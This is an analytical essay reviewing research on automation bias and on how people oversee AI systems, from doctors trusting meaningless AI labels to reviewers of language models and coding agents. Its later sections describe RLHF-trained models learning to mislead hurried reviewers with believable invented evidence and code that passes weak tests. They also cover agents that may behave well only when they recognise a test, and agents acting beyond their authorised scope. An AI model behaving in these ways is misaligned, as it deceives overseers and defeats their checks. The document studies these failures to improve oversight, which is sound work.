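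Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments on health care and monitoring tasks and found automation bias even among people with only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis and had high "verification complexity", meaning that checking the system's answer took a lot of mental work. A radiologist can't check a mammogram at a glance the way an operator can check a gauge, and the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed unmarked cancers although they had no other task. Lyell and Coiera caution that researchers report the bias in very different ways, and that few studies tested whether it was statistically significant compared with a control group.

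### Young defendants and short biographies

In the simulator, the researchers decided how often the software failed. Outside the laboratory, a system often becomes less reliable because it starts to receive different cases. Two studies tested how people respond to this, and their results seem to conflict. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, although it was less accurate on them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that people agreed with an AI less on such cases in two tasks, but not in a third.

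Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three prediction tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and guessed whether the person was a physician, surgeon, psychologist, teacher or professor. The researchers trained a simple model for each task but left some kinds of cases out of the training data. The models for defendants learned only from people aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for professions only from biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten of the kind left out.

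| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The models were only slightly more accurate than chance on the younger defendants. The main measure of trust was agreement, the share of cases in which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. Agreement was about ten percentage points lower for younger defendants than for older ones. In the profession task, it was slightly higher for the short biographies, by less than four points. Liu and colleagues conclude that people judging defendants seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong about the unfamiliar ones.

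Their own control groups make this doubtful. Only half of the participants saw the AI's predictions while they made their decisions, and one group never saw the AI at all. Agreement was lower for younger defendants in that group too, and its members can't have been reacting to an AI they had never seen. Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a person with accuracy h and a model with accuracy a answer yes-or-no questions independently, they agree in

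a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

of cases. With the figures for pretrial release, this is 54% for older defendants and 51% for younger ones. Agreement therefore falls by about three points simply because both are wrong more often. The rest of the drop may mean that the model judged older defendants by rules closer to those that ordinary people use.

A better test of the AI's influence compares people who saw its predictions with people who did not. In all three tasks, most of these comparisons showed that, on unfamiliar cases, people who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than people who did not see them. They were therefore following the AI to some extent where it was least reliable, which is compatible with Chiang and Yin's findings. The two papers may disagree mainly because agreement is a poor measure of reliance.

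Another difference Liu and colleagues mention is that the participants in Chiang and Yin's study knew the cases had changed. This should have made them more careful, so it does not explain why they relied on the model more. Perhaps they also found the unfamiliar cases harder, and people who are unsure of their own answer have a reason to defer even to a weak adviser.

To explain the task with the opposite result, Liu and colleagues suggest that long biographies made people confident enough to overrule correct predictions, while short ones left them unsure and more willing to turn to the AI. A simpler explanation is that people were more accurate on short biographies even when working alone (68%, compared with 64% on long ones), so they would agree with a correct AI more often whether or not they relied on it. The group that never saw the AI's predictions also agreed with more of the correct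 ones on short biographies, which supports this explanation.

The participants had little chance of noticing the change from experience, because they learned the right answers only for a few training examples. Learning the answers for all 20 cases would have helped little. With ten defendants of each kind, the model for pretrial release would be right on average about 6.8 times for older defendants and 5.5 times for younger ones, and chance alone often shifts such a difference by two cases in either direction. A person would need the outcomes of about 200 defendants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop statistically.

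An operator who has to decide today can't wait for 200 outcomes, so she needs another reason to doubt the system, such as knowing that its training data included nobody under 25. Chiang and Yin's result suggests that this knowledge may not be enough. The knowledge gives her a reason to discount the model's prediction but does not improve her own.

A tool for exploring the model did not help either. Some participants could change a defendant's details, such as his age, and watch how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, they found the AI's help more useful than did people who saw only a fixed explanation, but they agreed with its wrong predictions just as often. The sliders in the restaurant game studied by Schaffer and colleagues worked better, perhaps because players entered their own estimates before the adviser answered. The people judging defendants changed details after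 seeing the prediction, which showed them how the model's predictions varied but not whether they were right.

People do better when finding a model's weak spots is their whole task. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to search comments from an online community, see which ones a model had classed as toxic, and choose keywords for the comments on which the model could be trusted. When only the model's classifications of comments with those keywords were used, a larger share of the comments it reported were toxic. This was true both for a model trained on the same community's comments and for one trained on other data. However, the second model did so poorly on the new comments that reporting every comment with a chosen keyword, without any AI, gave better results.

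### Doctors and an AI's meaningless labels

The people in these studies mostly did not learn whether the AI had been right. Doctors often find out what happened to their patients, which should help them notice a system's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with doctors recruited online.

The 105 doctors in the first experiment had 13 years' experience on average. They imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients, of whom an AI had labelled 30 "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered under either label.

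At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. On average, they rated it 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for "lowly sensitive" ones. They also rated the AI's classification as fairly reliable, at 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The doctors' own decisions had helped to hide the error. They treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Since treated patients recovered more often, the expected number of recoveries in each group of 30 was

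"highly sensitive": 30 × (0.893 × 0.7 + 0.107 × 0.2) ≈ 19

"lowly sensitive": 30 × (0.557 × 0.7 + 0.443 × 0.2) ≈ 14

A doctor who counted recoveries under each label would have seen about five more among the "highly sensitive" patients, as the AI had led her to expect. But this was entirely because she had treated more of them. To discover this, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate. If she had given everyone the drug, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered, so about seven fewer "lowly sensitive" patients recovered because she trusted the label.

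In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect. Under either label, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The doctors treated 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They therefore believed that the drug worked and that the label made a difference. The table shows what an average doctor in each experiment could expect to see.

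| Per 30 patients with each label | Experiment 1, "highly" | Experiment 1, "lowly" | Experiment 2, "highly" | Experiment 2, "lowly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
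| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in recoveries can't fully explain the doctors' mistake. In the second experiment, both groups had the same number of recoveries, yet the ratings differed by slightly more than in the first. The ratings correspond more closely to the number of treated patients who recovered, which was higher for the "highly sensitive" group in both experiments. People often judge whether something works by how often they see it followed by success, and neglect the successes that occur without it. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality. In most of their comparisons, doctors who gave more doses also rated the drug more effective, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

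Some of the ratings may also reflect a misunderstanding of the question. A doctor who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover should have answered 70 for both groups in both experiments. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were very close to 70, so a doctor who read the question this way would have been wrong only about the other patients. On either reading, the two groups should have received the same rating.

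The evidence for some of these judgements was weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. Among treated patients, even a careful doctor could easily have found a gap of 15 percentage points between the two labels' recovery rates by chance. But chance would favour each label equally often, so it can't explain why the average doctor preferred the "highly sensitive" group. In the second experiment, the average doctor saw 13 of 19 untreated "lowly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 8 of 11 treated ones. That was enough to cast serious doubt on the drug, but the doctors still rated it near the middle of the scale.

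Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have acted sensibly. They knew nothing about the invented disease, and the instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI. In ordinary practice, doctors are right to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This can justify treating the first few patients according to their labels, but it justifies the final ratings less well, because each doctor had seen 60 outcomes by then. With real patients, doctors would also know about medical history and other illnesses, which might help them notice a bad label sooner.

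The experiments had no comparison group of doctors who worked without labels or with labels from a human expert, so they do not show that the AI's involvement made the doctors more trusting. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers did not attribute the labels to AI. Doctors who liked AI or thought this system was reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the other doctors did.

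A hospital could break this pattern by ignoring the labels of some randomly chosen patients, if that were ethical. The inspector's port avoided the same flaw by opening all 1,000 containers, regardless of how the program had marked them.

### Giving up on a system after seeing it err

Operators who do notice errors can overreact. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a good algorithm after seeing it err. In the flight simulator, by contrast, participants saw the software fail repeatedly and still did not watch it closely.

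One error is rarely enough to show that a system is unreliable. If a system errs once in its first ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The operator also has to consider whether she would do better alone. A program that is wrong in 20% of cases is still worth following for someone who would be wrong in 30%, unless she can tell which of its answers are wrong.

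*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) is a more recent study in which doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients, choosing from four possible illnesses each time. For each patient, the doctors gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their minds. After learning the right diagnosis, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right in 71% of cases, and the doctors were right in 74% without it. The AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

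When doctors' trust was low and the AI disagreed with them, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason treat both extremes of trust as harmful.

A rough calculation suggests that low trust was the bigger problem. Suppose a doctor who is right 74% of the time knows nothing about a case except the AI's confidence, c. When the two disagree, the AI is the better bet if

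0.26 × c > 0.74 × (1 − c)

which means that c must be above 74%. The AI's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 95%. A doctor who followed this rule throughout would reject about 46% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted her and accept about 26% of the wrong ones. Doctors with high trust therefore accepted no more wrong advice than this sensible rule would have led them to accept, while those with low trust rejected far more correct advice than it would. Real doctors know how sure they are of their own answer in each case, so they should be able to beat the rule.

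This is at most an indirect test of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, because nobody assigned the doctors to high or low trust, and some may have distrusted the AI before it made any mistakes. A direct test would give doctors the same AI, randomly vary whether its errors came early or late, and then compare how often they followed it on identical cases afterwards.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to correct both too little and too much trust. When a participant's trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions, this reduced mistaken reliance and mistaken rejection by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause before deciding made them accept wrong advice less often but did not stop them from rejecting good advice. Both methods depend on knowing how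 much a person trusts the system. The researchers asked after every case, which would be tiresome in a busy clinic, but they could not infer trust from behaviour alone accurately enough to stop asking.

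## People who review the answers and actions of language models

The doctors in these experiments chose among a few options and soon learned which was right. A person who reviews a language model's work often has neither advantage. The model may produce an essay, a program or a long series of actions, and an error can stay hidden until someone relies on the result. Developers also train language models on reviewers' verdicts, so reviewers who approve wrong answers may teach the model to produce more of the kind they miss.

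### Training a model on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

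Thirty-five hired reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, checked answers to questions about long texts. Each question had two possible answers. The model picked one and argued for it, and the reviewer had three minutes to decide which was right. In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for right decisions and did not know whether they were seeing the model from before or after RLHF.

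The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using people's ratings of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated the reviewers, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

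| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but a company that used approvals as its track record would have recorded a 14-point improvement in the programming model. In the first reading condition, reviewers of the trained model were wrong more than half the time.

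Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

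When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled reviewers far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, probably caused the misleading answers. The results may not carry over to today's systems, because the researchers used small models and short time limits. But more capable models also produce work that takes longer to check, so people reviewing some of it may be more rushed than the study's reviewers, who had ten minutes.

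Reviewers short of time look for signs of quality, but a language model's answer can have many of these signs and still be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated human and AI advisers from 1 to 7. Among advisers who were not consistently helpful, the AI scored much higher than the humans for persuasiveness (5.3 versus 4.4) but only slightly higher for reliability (4.0 versus 3.8). People can apparently notice that an adviser is more persuasive than reliable, at least when looking back on the conversation.

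### What expert reviewers catch

Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability. Later studies did, with conflicting results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on using AI to judge tutoring, cites research in which non-experts were more likely to rely too much on AI because they were less able to tell whether it was right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no evidence that experience helped.

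In an online survey, 86 participants who knew Python, two thirds of them professional developers, each reviewed ten short functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. Language models had written the assertions, and about half were wrong. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of all assertions are correct, one of these programmers' approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct only from 50% to about 59%. Participants' confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

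The most misleading assertion accompanied a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates. The assertion wrongly kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion raises an error because it checks for [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. To find the fault, a programmer had to consider what happens when the first list repeats an element, which neither of the function's examples showed.

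People took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion, compared with 97 seconds to accept one. Explanations in plain English did not improve their accuracy. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with complete explanations.

Neither years of experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy. A study of this size could have missed a modest effect. The task may also have required something that programming experience does not teach. Programmers usually write code and run it, but here they had to judge a dense logical statement by reading it.

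Reviewers may also have to check material outside their expertise. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that could let an attacker insert commands into a database. All three raised concerns about a surveillance feature that was hard to opt out of, and nobody clearly identified a contradiction about how the system should process its data. Three people are far too few to estimate detection rates, but the example shows why a single reviewer may be qualified to check only some parts of a model's output.

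Even experts who notice an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives, perhaps because an omission leaves less to look at, as with unmarked cancers. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

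This reluctance may be reasonable if the AI rarely errs. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong. At the rates in *EduPanel*, experts would object to 22 of those and to 95 of the 950 correct ones, so fewer than one objection in five would be justified. Acting on every objection would make many correct outputs worse, but ignoring them all would leave the 22 errors they identified uncorrected. An organisation would need to review the 117 disputed outputs again, which is much less work than reviewing all 1,000 again.

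Many published ratings of language models come from non-experts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites an overview in which only 28% of studies using human evaluators to assess computer-generated text recruited experts in the subject.

### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge its actions as well as its answers, often while it is still working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people do this with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time.

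People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

The rise in automatic approval could be a sign of complacency. After hundreds of successful sessions, a user may stop expecting errors, much as people in the flight simulator stopped watching software that behaved steadily. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users watch the work as a whole instead of inspecting each step, and intervene when something goes wrong. It argues that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring".

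The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so she has less need to interrupt. The move to automatic approval could therefore raise the interruption rate even if nobody watched more closely. If users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval, then

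new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

These are the observed totals even though no user's behaviour changed within either kind of session. The real rates are probably less extreme, and the calculation assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the conversations by hand.

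Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come only from people changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since those who disliked the agent's work had a reason to quit. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in a reassuring explanation, but it published enough detail for readers to see these alternatives.

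In its data on other companies' agents, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, so people are less involved in the work that is hardest to check. The true shares may be lower, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

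### Data that would separate complacency from selective checking

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know when the agent was wrong. Let w be the share of turns in which it goes wrong, s the chance that the user interrupts such a turn, and f the chance that she interrupts a turn that is going well. Then

interruption rate = w × s + (1 − w) × f

Suppose that the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns. A selective user who interrupts 45% of the wrong turns and 5% of the correct ones interrupts 9% of turns overall. An inattentive user who interrupts 9% of turns at random has the same interruption rate but stops only 9% of the errors.

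*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests measurements that could help. Organisations could plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its overseers catch. They could also track whether review time grows with the complexity of the work, whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise.

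Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether experienced users check selectively or have become complacent. A shorter review could mean that a user has stopped paying attention or that she has learned where to look. If users disagree with the agent less often, the agent may have improved. In a good test, new and experienced users would do the same tasks with the same planted errors, some trivial and some serious. Experienced users who check selectively should catch at least as many serious errors as beginners while letting more trivial ones pass, whereas complacent users should miss more of both.

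Testing reviewers with planted errors has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measured figure rather than the oversight. Users who expect planted errors may also check more carefully than usual, and invented errors may be easier or harder to find than those an agent makes.

### Code that looked fine

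In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to study 36 people who knew Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task and defective for the other two. One defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that explained the problem. The other was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

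Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Nearly all participants did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Number of the 71 tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
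| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without following this sequence. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not have revealed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

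Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would learn little about who was doing it well.

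Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The comparison is rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each given two silent defects. But it fits the idea that subject expertise helps when people can act on it. The participants could run the code on their own inputs and see a wrong result, whereas Kaufman and Murali's programmers mostly had to find a flaw in a single line by reasoning about it.

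Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the study does not support the idea that frequent users develop a better instinct for when to step in, nor does it refute Anthropic's explanation. The participants were using an unfamiliar agent, while experienced Claude Code users know that product and may have learned where it tends to fail. A study of 36 people could also miss a moderate benefit.

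Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about equally often in both rounds, but their later checks were better targeted and they recognised the results more often. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first solutions actually performed. One participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap in the questions. Users of real agents rarely get such prompt and complete feedback, although a company could provide more of it.

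A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and across the whole experiment participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

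### Do agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and use agents damages oversight. An agent's user must judge whether each proposed action is safe and correct while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying attention to what she approves. She also gets less practice at the work, so she becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

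They then argue that if a developer treats approval as a sign of success, tired users who accept confident summaries will reward the agent for writing them. The agent's work becomes easier to approve but harder to judge, which weakens the next user's scrutiny and repeats the cycle. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports one part of this argument. When the reward reflected hurried reviewers' habits, models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The experiment did not test whether reviewers get worse over time or whether their worse judgements then affect training.

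The other links rest on automation research, interviews, programmers' own accounts and early studies of AI use. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Even if that result holds up, it does not show that someone who has supervised a coding agent for a year catches fewer of its errors. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* got better, but over a single session and with feedback that working programmers often lack, so that study does not show what happens over a year either.

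Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply is strongest for actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the other actions, a user may be able to inspect the result afterwards and correct it if she notices the error.

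They also reject the view that better explanations and logs will be enough, because these can be wrong and a tired person may not read them. The useless comments on assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment are a small example. They also disagree that better training will make oversight unnecessary, because this assumes capabilities nobody has demonstrated and because people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they have checked something.

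Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want companies to reserve approval for consequential decisions, and to let people review related changes together. The two sides disagree mainly over how well users manage without such help. The interruption data cannot settle this question, but the planted errors in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that many users will miss faults that automatic checks do not reveal.

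### When an agent's record covers shorter tasks

Errors that users miss count as successes in an agent's track record. The participants in that experiment noticed 39% of silent defects. If an operator notices the same share, 300 tasks without a known defect support an upper bound of about 2.6% on the rate of such defects, rather than the 1% given by the rule of three.

An accurate record can still mislead if the next task is longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success and tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit because METR's tasks do not allow reliable measurements beyond that length.

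For a rough idea of the rates at other lengths, take 16 hours as the exact figure and suppose that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length doubles. Then

odds of success = (16 / length in hours)^0.83

This gives success rates of about 97% for 15-minute tasks, 91% for one-hour tasks and 64% for eight-hour tasks. An operator who had given the agent only 15-minute tasks would have seen it fail about 3% of the time. If she then gave it an eight-hour task because of that record, the risk of failure would be about 36%, or twelve times as high.

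She could not find the success rate for long tasks just by multiplying the rate for short ones. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, 80% success at three hours would imply 50% at about nine hours. The agent still succeeded half the time at 16 hours, perhaps because a single easy step can take a person many hours, or because some tasks are hard for the agent whatever their length. But Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

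Ordinary use gives operators little experience of agents working for long stretches. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes. These times cannot be compared with METR's, since an agent may finish in minutes what would take a person hours. Anthropic points out that METR also tests models in an idealised setting, without human help or real consequences. An operator who corrects the agent along the way may get better results than METR did, while unclear instructions or unreliable data may make them worse.

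### When an agent recognises a test

An operator can estimate a task's length before she assigns it, but it is harder for her to tell whether the agent behaved differently during its tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that such behaviour could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

Suppose an agent recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 1,000 tests without misconduct, only about 100 would be evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of misconduct would rise from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognised every test, the record would set no bound. This is the worst case, since an agent may behave no differently when it recognises a test. But a developer who does not know how often the agent recognises tests, or how it behaves when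 it does, cannot tell which bound applies.

Some tests are hard to distinguish from real work. When Anthropic examined its customers' agents, it could not always tell whether an apparent data theft or financial trade was real, and it suspected that many of the riskiest actions were part of evaluations. Realistic tests should give better evidence of how an agent will behave in real use, although a test that looks real to the people running it may still contain clues that let the model detect it.

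In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorised scope during tests. Developers can therefore still find serious misconduct through testing, whether or not the agents recognise the tests. But someone has to examine what an agent did as well as what it delivered, because an operator who records only whether the agent finished the task could count a run with unauthorised actions as a success.

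## Ways to judge whether a track record applies

### Comparing the case with the conditions of the record

The easiest check is to write down the conditions under which a system produced its track record and compare each new use with them. At the port, the list might include the dates of the 1,000 containers, their types and shippers, the scanner, the version of the program and how staff looked for errors. If it showed no refrigerated containers, an inspector facing one would quickly see that the track record did not cover it.

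The sheet can help even if nobody understands what might go wrong. A line giving the longest tested run would have shown the Patriot crew at Dhahran that 100 hours was far outside the record, even if nobody had yet found the clock error. The sheet's writers should therefore include plain facts such as dates, places and durations, as well as the conditions they believe are important.

European law will soon require suppliers to provide some of this information. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the instructions for high-risk AI systems. They must state the level of accuracy the developer found in testing and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance on particular groups of people and describe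 the data used for training and testing. This would help a hospital whose patients are older than those in the training data, but it would help less with something like Covid-19, which developers in 2015 could not have described.

Writing the sheet may take a few hours, and someone has to keep it up to date. Using it well is harder, because every case differs from the record in some way. An inspector who opened every container with an unlisted feature would end up opening nearly all of them, so she also has to ask the program's maker which features matter.

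### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can compare every input with thousands of earlier ones by eye, but software can. One simple method measures how far a new case is from the most similar familiar case:

1. Describe each familiar case with a few numbers, such as the average density of the cargo and the share of the image taken up by machinery. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that the choice of units does not matter.
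2. Set aside 1,000 familiar cases. For each one, find the distance to the nearest of the remaining familiar cases.
3. Sort these 1,000 distances and choose a threshold that only 50 of them exceed.
4. Find the distance from each new case to its nearest familiar case, and flag the new case if the distance is above the threshold.

With two measurements, x and y, the distance between two cases is

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

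Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the refrigerated container is at (0.4, 3.1) and the nearest familiar container is at (0.1, 0.9). The distance between them is √(0.3² + 2.2²) ≈ 2.2, so the software flags the refrigerated container.

The third step sets the false alarm rate at about 5% without using any novel cases. The share of novel cases that the software will catch is much harder to establish, because nobody has a representative sample of them in advance. A developer can test the software on novel cases she has thought of, but the result may not hold for others.

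In an invented example, 1% of 10,000 cases are novel, and the software flags 80% of the novel cases and 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

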